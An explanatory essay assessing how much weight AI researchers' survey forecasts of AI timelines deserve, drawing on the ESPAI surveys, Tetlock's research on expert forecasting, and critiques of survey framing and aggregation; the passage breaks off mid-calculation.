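# AI researchers as forecasters: how much weight expert surveys on AI timelines deserve

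## What the surveys ask and three views of their worth

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, given as a date or as probabilities over dates. One way to get such forecasts is to ask the people who build AI. The longest-running survey of this kind is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Journalists and policy writers often cite its dates, but critics argue that being good at building AI doesn't make someone good at predicting its progress.

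AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the newest results, from the 2024 round. The respondents had all published at leading AI venues, and the subtitle summarises their view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The most familiar date, however, comes from the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), still used that date as the latest figure from a large expert survey.

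### Who answers

Grace's team picks its experts by where they publish, not by reputation. For the 2023 round, they listed researchers who had published in 2022 at six venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. (The 2022 round had covered only NeurIPS and ICML.) According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), they found email addresses for 20,066 people, 92% of the list. Of those addresses, 1,607 failed, and 2,778 of the remaining 18,459 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. In an earlier pilot, the team had offered payment to one random group of 1,003 researchers but not to another. After comparing response rates, they offered everybody $50.

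A 15% response rate biases the results only if the people who replied think differently from those who didn't. As a precaution, the team's invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 95% of those who began the survey finished it, so few people quit because of the questions. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method also compares people who replied with those who did not. Women took part at about 66% of the base rate. People with an undergraduate degree from Asia took part at 84% of it, and since that group expects human-level AI sooner, a perfectly representative sample would probably have produced a somewhat earlier date. These comparisons cover demographic traits but not the opinions of the 85% who did not reply, and the FAQ lists non-response among the survey's serious limitations.

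The central question concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as arriving when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are told to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. They are also told to "Think feasibility, not adoption." For 39 narrower tasks, from folding laundry to writing a history essay, the questionnaire defines "feasible" to mean that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for the task in under a year if it chose to. A milestone can therefore count as reached years before anyone sells a product or loses a job.

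A separate group of respondents answered a question about full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. This question includes the same instruction about feasibility as the HLMI question, which Sarma and colleagues overlook when they describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Respondents still put FAOL decades later than HLMI.

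### From three answers to one curve

The survey randomly assigns each respondent one of two question formats, which they keep throughout. In both, respondents give three pairs of a year and a probability. In the fixed-probabilities framing, they say how many years will pass before the chance of HLMI reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years framing, they say how probable HLMI is within 10, 20 and 40 years.

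Three points are not a forecast for every year, so the analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's answers. They use the cumulative form of the gamma distribution, a family of curves that starts at zero today and climbs towards 100%. Two numbers fix its shape. Two numbers cannot in general satisfy three points exactly, so the curve passes near the answers and not always through them. Call respondent i's curve Fᵢ(t), the probability that HLMI has arrived within t years. The aggregate forecast is the plain average of all N curves:

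F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)] / N

The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%. It can differ from both the middle respondent's date and the average of everybody's dates. For example, three people might have curves with the simplest gamma shape (the exponential) that reach 50% after 10, 20 and 100 years. Their middle answer is 20 years and their average answer is about 43, but the averaged curve reaches 50% after about 23.

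Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement. When a respondent in the fixed-years framing answers 5%, 10% and 20%, the fitted curve is extrapolated to a year for even odds that the respondent never named. The method also cannot represent a respondent's suspicion that HLMI will never arrive, because every gamma curve ends at 100%.

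By this method, the 1,714 people who answered the HLMI question in 2023 gave it a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues on both rounds, gives 2060 as the 50% date from the 2022 survey, although AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) had first put it at 2059. The date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years between 2022 and 2023. The published 2023 curve has a narrower confidence band than the 2022 curve because the sample was larger, so the narrowing doesn't show growing agreement. Individual forecasts remain scattered, some within a few years and others far into the next century or beyond.

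### The argument for discounting the dates

The critics' case has a simple form:

1. Forecasting is a skill of its own, separate from knowledge of the subject.
2. AI research neither selects people for that skill nor trains them in it.
3. The answers that AI researchers give show that they lack it.
4. Their dates therefore deserve limited weight.

Much of the skill that the first premise refers to is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 70% chance, about seventy of them will happen. People who know a great deal about a field can still be badly calibrated about its future.

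In support of the second premise, a machine learning researcher can publish for years on one class of algorithm without stating a dated probability that anyone later scores. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a 2025 review by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that such specialists are not necessarily good at judging broad trends across the field. Most respondents had not made a study of advanced AI either. Only 10.3% said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs. That question did not ask about dates, so it is indirect evidence, but it is consistent with people improvising an answer.

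Grace and colleagues, who ran the survey, concede much of this. They write that their respondents are experts in AI research, "not AI forecasting", and may lack both general forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect AI's development.

The argument depends mostly on its third premise, because the other two give only a reason not to presume skill, which is weaker than evidence of its absence. The main evidence is that respondents' dates shift with the wording of the question. But "limited weight" is a comparative judgment that depends on what other sources are available, and people who accept all four steps still disagree about which source to turn to next.

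### Looking to practised forecasters

If forecasting is the missing skill, one remedy is to ask people who have shown it. Philip Tetlock, a political scientist whose studies of expert judgement underlie much of this debate, gave the name superforecasters to the most accurate participants in forecasting tournaments. These tournaments mostly concern world events a few months to a year or so away. On Metaculus, a public website, anyone who registers can put probabilities on thousands of questions. The site scores users once the outcomes are known, and its combined forecast gives more weight to those with better records. *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander's essay on attempts to forecast AI, presents turning to prediction experts as the natural next step after the surveys, because AI experts seemed unprepared for hard prediction questions.

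The case for trusting superforecasters on AI timelines is their record on hundreds of past questions with known answers, rather than the knowledge of the technology that AI researchers have. But almost all of those answers arrived quickly. Nobody has a long record of scored forecasts about technologies two decades off, and 80,000 Hours doubts that success at forecasting near-term events carries over to distant and radically new ones. It also notes that superforecasters often know little about AI, and that the Metaculus users who answer AI questions appear to be unusually enthusiastic about the subject.

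### Keeping the surveys as rough evidence

Grace (2025) defends the surveys in the same AI Impacts FAQ, arguing that forecasts from informed people are worth having even though there is little reason to think them highly reliable. She says readers should treat them as "rough estimates", which more often call for dedicated analysis than for action on the exact numbers.

Grace and colleagues think AI researchers are in a good position to make educated guesses because they know the technology and have watched it develop. Grace concedes that answers so far apart must be fairly inaccurate individually, but adds that this leaves open whether the group's combined judgement is good. If each person's mistakes are independent of everyone else's, the survey's size helps, because averaging 1,714 answers shrinks the resulting error roughly fortyfold (the square root of the number of answers). Averaging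 does not reduce a bias that the whole field shares, which could arise if researchers read the same papers or are similarly cautious.

Grace also argues that a government deciding whether to hurry a technology along or regulate it carefully is already relying on a guess about the future. She would use a trustworthy quantitative model if one existed, but otherwise she prefers the stated guesses of many well-informed people to the unstated guesses of whoever is making policy.

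She also values the surveys because they refute a claim people had often made, that nobody working in AI worried about it destroying humanity. The median respondent in 2023 gave a 5% chance to human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe, and the median was the same among those who had barely thought about the matter before. This refutes the claim even if the respondents are poorly calibrated. Her argument is about risk, and it applies only partly to dates. The surveys could show that many researchers take HLMI within a couple of decades seriously, but not that 2047 is a better forecast than 2040 or 2060.

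### Preferring measurements and models

80,000 Hours reviews five groups whose forecasts people cite and gives a reason for caution about each. Its table lists the year by which each group saw a 25% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI that can do most of what people can. The groups used different definitions. The researchers answered about HLMI, while the last three groups used a four-part Metaculus test that includes robotics.

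| Group and year of forecast | 25% chance by | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company leaders (2025) | 2026 | See the next systems first | Reasons to hype their own work |
| Published AI researchers (2023) | about 2032 | Understand the technology | No forecasting expertise |
| Metaculus users (2025) | 2027 | Skill with near-term questions | Seem selected for interest in AI |
| Superforecasters in a 2022 tournament | 2047 | Skill with near-term questions | Know less about AI |
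| Samotsvety, a superforecasting team (2023) | about 2029 | Outstanding record, more knowledge of AI | Selected for interest in AI |

The last two rows make it harder to rely on practised forecasters to settle the date, because two groups with the right credentials gave answers to the same question that are eighteen years apart. Part of the gap must be due to timing, since the tournament took place before ChatGPT appeared, and part may be due to who joined. The reviewer gives some weight to every group, concludes that expert opinion can neither establish nor rule out AGI before 2030, and mostly prefers to reason "bottom up" from the drivers of progress.

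Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take that approach in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They start from an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI itself. They compare that pace with their earlier expectations and conclude that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027. Critics can dispute the estimate or how the date was derived from it, which they can't do when a survey respondent gives only a probability.

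These estimates still depend on judgement, though. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate, and the 80% is an admitted guess. Forecasts from explicit models also change. Alexander describes how Ajeya Cotra estimated, for the funder Open Philanthropy, when someone could afford the computing power to train an AI on the scale of a human brain. Her central date moved from 2052 in 2020 to 2040 two years later, partly because she had corrected a cost and lowered her threshold, and partly because language models had impressed her. Sarma and colleagues find that the whole field, including its models, lacks resolved forecasts against which to check its calibration. They advise planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios, not as single dates to plan around.

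### What doubt does not license

Even if the critics are right that the surveys are poor forecasts, Alexander thinks it is cheating to adjust the dates for experts' supposed biases. He has watched some people predict HLMI later than the respondents did, on the grounds that experts fall for hype about their own field, and others predict it sooner, on the grounds that experts cling to the status quo and are surprised by new things. Each camp is sure that only the other is biased. He argues that the forecasters have usually thought about these biases already, so a reader who shifts the date is replacing their corrections with one made on the spot.

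The point is sound as a matter of probability. Trusting a forecast less means spreading out its probability curve, which puts more probability on both the next few years and the distant future. Moving the middle of the curve requires evidence that the forecasters have tended to err in one direction. Unreliability alone is not evidence of that, but Alexander's warning is no reason to ignore such evidence if it exists.

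The dispute over how much weight the surveys deserve is therefore about three questions. Does knowing a subject make someone better at forecasting it? Are the respondents' answers inconsistent because they are guessing, or only because poll answers usually vary with the wording of the question? Were researchers or practised forecasters more accurate about the AI milestones whose outcomes are now known?

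## Does knowing a subject make someone good at forecasting it?

The critics' first premise is that forecasting is a skill separate from knowledge of the subject. The best-known evidence comes from Philip Tetlock, who in the mid-1980s began asking professional observers of politics and economics to put probabilities on future events. He published his results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

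### Tetlock's experts and their rivals

Tetlock recruited 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on political and economic trends. They typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience, according to Collins's detailed book summary, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. A typical question offered three outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between, and the expert divided ten points among them. Most forecasts looked one, three or five years ahead. *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007) reports 82,361 forecasts by 2003, whereas *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports about 29,000 predictions. The larger figure probably counts each of the three outcomes separately.

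The experts answered questions both inside and outside their own fields, so Tetlock could compare specialists with well-informed outsiders. The specialists did barely better, if at all. Simple extrapolation, which predicts more of the same, beat the average expert, and more sophisticated statistical models did so by a wide margin.

The average expert seems to have done slightly better than chance, which here means assigning equal probabilities to all three outcomes, but accounts differ. Tschoegl and Armstrong write that the experts frequently did worse than chance, and Collins writes that they barely did better. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) complain that reviewers exaggerated the failure, and deny that the book showed experts were no better than dart-throwing chimpanzees.

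The economist Bryan Caplan objects, in Bet On It's *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert*, that Tetlock's questions were "too hard for experts, and too easy for chimps". The three ranges already ruled out absurd answers, such as growth of a million per cent, so even a random guesser benefited from some of the experts' knowledge. Collins replies that extrapolation is the fairer benchmark, and that the experts did worse than it. Caplan's objection still matters for AI timelines, because a question that asks for a year has no ranges to help a guesser, so knowledge could count for more there than it did in Tetlock's data.

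Some knowledge clearly did help. Tetlock also tested undergraduates at Berkeley, who did far worse than the experts. This result fits Armstrong's 1980 proposal, made after reviewing about a dozen small studies, that expertise improves forecasts only up to a low threshold.

### How an overconfident expert loses

Philip Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that his main finding was that experts were overconfident. When they were 90% sure that something would happen, it happened about 70% of the time (*Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*).

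The Brier score shows what this costs. For one forecast it is the squared gap between the stated probability f and the outcome x, where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (f − x)²

A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible scores 1, and a person who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose an expert gives each of ten events a 90% chance and seven of them happen. The expert scores 0.01 on each of those seven and 0.81 on each of the other three, which averages 0.25. An amateur who gives each event a 60% chance scores 0.16 on each of the seven and 0.36 on each of the three, which averages 0.22. The amateur scores better by being more cautious, while the expert does no better than someone who always says 50%.

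When a forecaster gives the same probability f to a group of events, and a share p of them happen, the average score splits into two parts:

Average Brier score = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first part, which measures miscalibration, is 0.04 for the expert and 0.01 for the amateur. The second part is 0.21 for both, because neither distinguished the events that would happen from those that wouldn't. An expert who did, giving 90% to the seven that happened and 10% to the other three, would score 0.01 overall. Knowing a subject can therefore improve forecasts a lot, but only if it helps the forecaster tell which events will happen.

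### Foxes and hedgehogs

Tetlock's better forecasters differed from the others in their style of thinking, not in their years of experience or whether they worked in their own field. Using labels borrowed from Isaiah Berlin, he contrasted foxes, who combine several ideas, tolerate ambiguity and change their minds, with hedgehogs, who interpret events through one favourite theory and tend to be confident in it. Foxes were better calibrated and better at separating what would happen from what wouldn't. According to Collins, when an event surprised them, foxes moved their beliefs about 59% as far as probability theory required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs.

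Even the foxes forecast less accurately than simple rules. When Tetlock had experts split the question of Canada's break-up into many detailed scenarios, the foxes' probabilities added up to 209% on average.

Another result supports using surveys. The average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was more accurate than 95% of individual hedgehogs and about as accurate as the average of the foxes' forecasts. Hedgehogs held many different theories, so their extreme errors partly cancelled out. The same could happen in a survey of AI researchers, unless most of them favour the same theory.

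### What the Good Judgment Project added

Tetlock's experts had little incentive to do their best, because he had promised them anonymity and there were no public winners or losers. ESPAI's respondents have a similarly weak incentive, since their $50 did not depend on accuracy. In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, began a contest in which five research teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities for hundreds of world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won.

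Each year the project put the top 2% of its forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, into elite teams. Tetlock and colleagues report that these forecasters did not fall back towards the average from one year to the next, and that they improved on every standard measure of accuracy. Some experts whom the project consulted had expected them to fall back, as people who had won by luck would.

This is good evidence that the skill is real, but it doesn't show how much of it came from the individuals themselves. Superforecasters also had talented teammates and a flattering title, and Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they hadn't yet tested how well the same people would have done without the title. Training and teamwork each improved accuracy by roughly 10%, and a better formula for combining forecasts improved it by about 35% over a plain average. ESPAI's aggregate forecast is a plain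 average, so its analysts could try some of these methods without changing whom they ask.

In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) studied 743 of the project's participants, who made more than 150,000 forecasts over two years, and describe them as more intelligent and more knowledgeable about politics than the general population. Because the participants had some political knowledge as well as forecasting skill, the project does not show that skill can replace knowledge.

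AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that most of the project's questions concerned events more than a month but less than a year away. One asked whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. Forecasters who answer such questions soon learn how accurate they were and can adjust.

### When expert intuition deserves trust

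Daniel Kahneman was known for exposing errors in professional judgment, and Gary Klein for studying firefighters and others whose snap judgments were often excellent. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that expert intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must have stable links between identifiable cues and the events that follow, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those links through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. A nurse on a ward for newborns can meet both conditions, because sick infants show early signs and the nurse soon learns which of them had an infection. Someone picking stocks fails the first, because the price already reflects any useful public information.

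Long-range AI forecasters lack tested cues and get little feedback. They have some cues, such as the growth in computing power on which Cotra built her estimate, but HLMI has never arrived, so nobody has seen which cues come shortly before it. Feedback is an even bigger problem. The 2016 ESPAI respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI within about 45 years, so most of them would have retired before learning the answer. They would also learn the outcome of only one event, which is almost no evidence of how well calibrated they were.

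Kahneman and Klein add that professionals are often expert at some parts of their work but not others. Weather forecasters, for example, predict temperature better than hail. A machine learning researcher who sees the results of experiments every week may become very good at guessing which experiment will work, without getting any better at predicting when a milestone decades away will arrive. The researcher may feel equally confident in both kinds of prediction, and Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

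Their conditions apply to intuition, though, and a forecaster who uses an explicit model does not rely on intuition alone. They also make a stronger claim, that long-term political forecasting "must fail" because large historical developments are too complex. If the same were true of AI, replacing researchers with superforecasters would not help, because the task itself would be the problem.

### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

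Tetlock had some data that could test this stronger claim. In 1988 and 1997 he asked small groups how likely countries were to openly become nuclear powers, and how likely they were to see their borders change or a region break away, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The last of these periods ended in 2022. Four of the 13 forecasters in 1988 were experts on nuclear proliferation. Of the 34 in 1997, 11 were experts on proliferation and 9 on borders. The rest were highly educated generalists.

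The table gives their average Brier scores, where lower is better. The last column shows the score for giving every country the same probability, equal to how often such changes turned out to happen. No forecaster could have known that frequency in advance.

| Subject and horizon | Experts | Non-experts | Same probability for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
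| Proliferation, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Proliferation, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Proliferation experts beat the generalists, but border experts did not. Both groups beat the last column at 10 and 25 years, so forecasting that far ahead is not always hopeless. The proliferation experts' advantage came almost entirely from better distinguishing the countries that went nuclear from those that didn't. Over 25 years, they gave the first set an average probability of 72% and the second 9%, while the generalists gave 52% and 13%.

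The experts' lead over generalists in forecasting nuclear proliferation also grew over longer periods. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a follow-up by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, measured how well forecasters distinguished events that happened from those that didn't, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. The experts scored 0.98 at 5 years and 0.97 at 25, while the generalists fell from 0.93 to 0.89. Tetlock and colleagues favour an explanation from the political scientist Daniel Treisman, who argues that expertise helps most when events follow causes regular enough to learn but not obvious to everyone. Specialists can check whether a country has the technical means and political motives it needs to build a bomb, but borders change for too many different reasons for expertise to help much.

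The researchers had also suspected that specialists would exaggerate the dangers that make their field important, but the proliferation experts overstated the risk less than the generalists did. This is slight evidence against assuming that AI researchers' dates must be too early because they are excited about their work.

Most forecasters who saw a noticeable risk over five years raised their estimates too little for the longer periods, though the proliferation experts made this error least. If the chance of an event is 20% in each five-year period, it should reach 36% after ten years and 67% after 25. ESPAI respondents make a similar judgment when they give probabilities of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years, although the chance of HLMI need not stay constant from year to year.

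Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that this study can support little. They chose slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a reasonable chance, and participants answered at about one country a minute. The proliferation result depends on just three countries that acquired nuclear weapons: India, Pakistan and North Korea. I would put no weight on the exact size of the result, but even a small study can refute the claim that experts can never have an advantage at long range.

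### From political analysts to AI researchers

It is hard to say whether AI timelines are more like proliferation or borders. AI has technical prerequisites that specialists understand better than outsiders do, which suggests proliferation. But the experts in 1988 were predicting who would acquire a bomb that already existed, while AI researchers are predicting when a new technology will be invented.

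Tetlock's original experts are also an imperfect comparison because they mostly studied politics and economics from the outside, whereas ESPAI surveys people who help build the technology they are forecasting. Bueno de Mesquita (2010), in *Judging Judgment*, argues that Tetlock chose experts for how many facts they knew rather than for their command of theory and method, so the kind of expertise that helps "remains an open question". Bueno de Mesquita has a stake in this, since he builds forecasting models that he says outperform experts. His point could support relying on AI researchers' forecasts, since they know a good deal about the mechanisms behind progress in their field, but it could equally count against doing so, because knowing how to train a model is not a method for predicting dates.

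Tetlock found that specialists were about as accurate as informed outsiders. Even if that result carried over fully to AI, it would give readers no reason to prefer an outsider's date for HLMI to a researcher's, so it supports less than critics sometimes claim. His outsiders were also professionals who followed world affairs, so their counterparts in AI would be people who follow the field closely. The Berkeley undergraduates' poor results are a reason not to turn to the general public.

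AI researchers deserve less weight than another group only if that group forecasts better. Superforecasters are the obvious candidates, but their record covers short-range questions, so they have had no more feedback on twenty-year forecasts than AI researchers have. Such forecasts are also hard to score, as Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains, so even a long wait may not produce a clear record. Superforecasters may have useful general habits, such as caution about extreme probabilities and a readiness to update. These would mainly improve calibration, whereas the proliferation experts did better because they knew which cases were different.

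## What the surveys' inconsistent answers show

We can find errors in forecasts of HLMI before it arrives, because if two answers to the same question contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong. The critics' third premise, that AI researchers' own answers show a lack of forecasting skill, rests mainly on two such contradictions in ESPAI.

### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2116, 69 years later than for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Grace and colleagues found a gap of more than sixty years in each of the survey's first three rounds.

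| Survey | HLMI, 50% chance by | FAOL, 50% chance by | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

This is odd because jobs are made of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do all the tasks that make up a surgeon's job, and the same goes for every other job. FAOL should therefore come no later than HLMI. It could even come sooner, since some tasks belong to no job. For any year t, then:

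P(FAOL by t) ≥ P(HLMI by t)

The survey's averages reverse this. The probability of HLMI reaches 50% in 2047, but when Adamczewski reran the original analysis, the probability of FAOL did not reach 20% until 2051.

Grace's team also asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level ability their own research area had covered since they began working in it. At the same pace, the remaining distance would take a median of 19 years. That is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far below the 93 for FAOL, though each estimate covers only one area and doesn't account for any acceleration.

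### Seventeen years or thirty-four

The second contradiction is within the HLMI question. The 50% date was 17 years away for people who answered in the fixed-probabilities framing and 34 years away for those who answered in the fixed-years framing. The probability of HLMI by 2043, 20 years after the survey, is therefore above 50% on the first group's curve and below 50% on the second's.

This conflict also appears in the raw answers, which Adamczewski tabulates, so the curve-fitting did not create it. Respondents asked when the probability would reach 50% gave a median answer of 20 years. Those asked for the probability within a given number of years gave a median of 30% for 20 years, and 50% only for 40 years.

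The fixed-years framing also produced later dates for other milestones in all three rounds. Alexander gives an example from 2016, when respondents gave an image-classification milestone a 50% chance of being reached by 2020 in one framing and by 2026 in the other.

Each respondent saw only one format, so the inconsistency is in the aggregate answers and not necessarily in any individual's. Most individual answers were consistent, and the analysts discarded only about 3% for giving probabilities that fell as the years went by, which is impossible. Random assignment makes it very unlikely that one group contained more sceptics, so if the groups had swapped formats, their dates would probably have swapped too. A person who saw both versions might notice the conflict and resolve it, but the survey can't show which answer they would keep.

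Alexander suspects that respondents make up their opinions on the spot. He compares them to people in a 2010 poll, who were more willing to let "gays" serve in the military than to let "homosexuals" serve. A change of word can sway people only if they don't have a settled view. ESPAI's respondents fit this description fairly well, since only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive.

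Respondents who doubt that HLMI will ever arrive may also find it easier to express that doubt in the fixed-years format, where they can give low probabilities for all three years. In the other format, they have to name a year for a 90% chance or take the unusual step of writing "never". This could explain part of the effect, but it would not show which format gets closer to what respondents believe.

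### Could the two milestones mean different things?

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap between HLMI and FAOL, but they point to differences between the questions that might make it less irrational than it looks. Those differences cannot explain the conflict between the 17-year and 34-year estimates, because both groups answered about the same milestone.

Only the HLMI respondents were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. People forecasting FAOL could allow for wars or economic collapse, which would push their dates back, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Suppose both groups gave an even chance by 2047 if science continues undisturbed. For the FAOL forecast to stay below 20% by that year, its respondents would have to put the chance of major disruption above 60%, leaving less than 40% for undisturbed science (0.4 × 50% = 20%).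 Few AI researchers are likely to think disruption that probable.

The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated, and estimated a date for it. They therefore had a hard case in mind when they reached the FAOL question, whereas the HLMI respondents had only the phrase "every task". If that is the reason, the FAOL answers may be the more considered ones. But it would also mean that respondents' opinions are unsettled enough for a few minutes' thought about particular jobs to move the average by decades.

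People may also think of an occupation as more than its tasks. A surgeon takes responsibility, reassures patients and holds a licence, and a respondent may doubt that a machine could fill that role even if it could perform every operation. Respondents could also easily make the RAND reviewers' mistake during a long questionnaire and forecast adoption instead of feasibility. In that case the two dates do not contradict each other, but the FAOL date does not measure what it is defined to measure.

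### Which choices move the date

Adamczewski's 2024 reanalysis of the 2023 data separates the effects of the analysts' choices from those of the questions. He first replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass exactly through each person's three answers. Some of the original fits were very poor. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. Correcting these errors hardly changed the aggregate.

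The method of averaging mattered much more. Adamczewski takes the median of the probabilities for each year instead of the mean. If three people give probabilities of 0%, 5% and 70%, the mean is 25% and the median is 5%. The choice is especially awkward for FAOL because, by 2080, one cluster of respondents gives probabilities near 0% and another gives probabilities near 100%, with few in between. Averaging the years instead of the probabilities would be worse, because Grace's team enters "never" as 100 million years, which makes the average answer for a 50% chance of FAOL about 784,000 years.

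His other large change was to pool the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight, treating them as two wordings of one question. He argues that readers will remember a single headline date whatever the analysts do, and that publishing two lets readers pick the one they prefer. Of 20 articles he checked that cited the 2023 results, seven reported at least one of the two dates; six of these gave only the HLMI date and one gave both.

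| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method (rerun) | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski would rather report the range from 2048 to 2103 than just 2073, because a single year doesn't show the uncertainty in the combined forecast or the disagreement among respondents. A quarter of respondents gave automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%.

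The range is an improvement, but it also depends on debatable choices. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that pooling is right and very low confidence that the median is better than the mean. If respondents understood HLMI and FAOL as different events, the pooled curve describes neither. He replies that Grace's team already pools the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers. Rejecting all pooling across wordings would therefore also mean rejecting the familiar 2047 estimate.

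### Do other groups escape the problem?

ESPAI's contradictions are visible because its designers randomly varied the wording of its questions. A survey with only one version of each question can't reveal a framing effect, however large. The relevant comparison for the critics' argument is therefore with other groups who have answered more than one version of a question.

*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) reports the most dramatic case. Karger is research director of the Forecasting Research Institute. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), superforecasters and subject experts answered the same questions. His team also surveyed several hundred college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters' figure and the experts'.

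The team then asked the same people to answer in the form "1 in X", and gave them examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower than before. Unlike ESPAI's respondents, these people had changed their own answers.

It is not clear which answer was better. When the researchers removed the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest number still on the list, so they may have meant only "as unlikely as possible". But a reference point can also help. In the interview, Rodriguez first guessed that fewer than one American in a million dies of a bee or wasp sting, then heard the figure for lightning and revised the guess to one in 70,000, which is closer to the true figure of about one in 50,000.

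At the time of the interview, Karger's team had not tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters. Grace and colleagues suggest that AI researchers' quantitative training may partly protect them, but do not test this. The size of the effect also does not carry over to timelines, because people find it hard to tell one very small probability from another, whereas most of the dispute over HLMI concerns probabilities between 10% and 90%. The experiment shows that intelligent adults can be extremely sensitive to wording, but it does not measure how sensitive practised forecasters are.

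The same institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. One question described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that even the slow scenario was demanding. In it, AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots could load a dishwasher in some homes. Bouchard argued that, without an option for stagnation, the scenarios might anchor respondents to expect more progress.

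One of the LEAP report's authors replied that respondents only had to choose the best match, which left room for slower outcomes, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened. The author also said that people can reasonably dispute whether tasks and occupations are equivalent. Bouchard accepted that the amount of bias can't be measured from a single version of the question, so anchoring is still only suspected.

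A second objection led to a correction. The report had said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. In fact the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed why the two numbers can differ. Suppose, adapting titotal's figures, that a respondent gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The respondent expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share is then:

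0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

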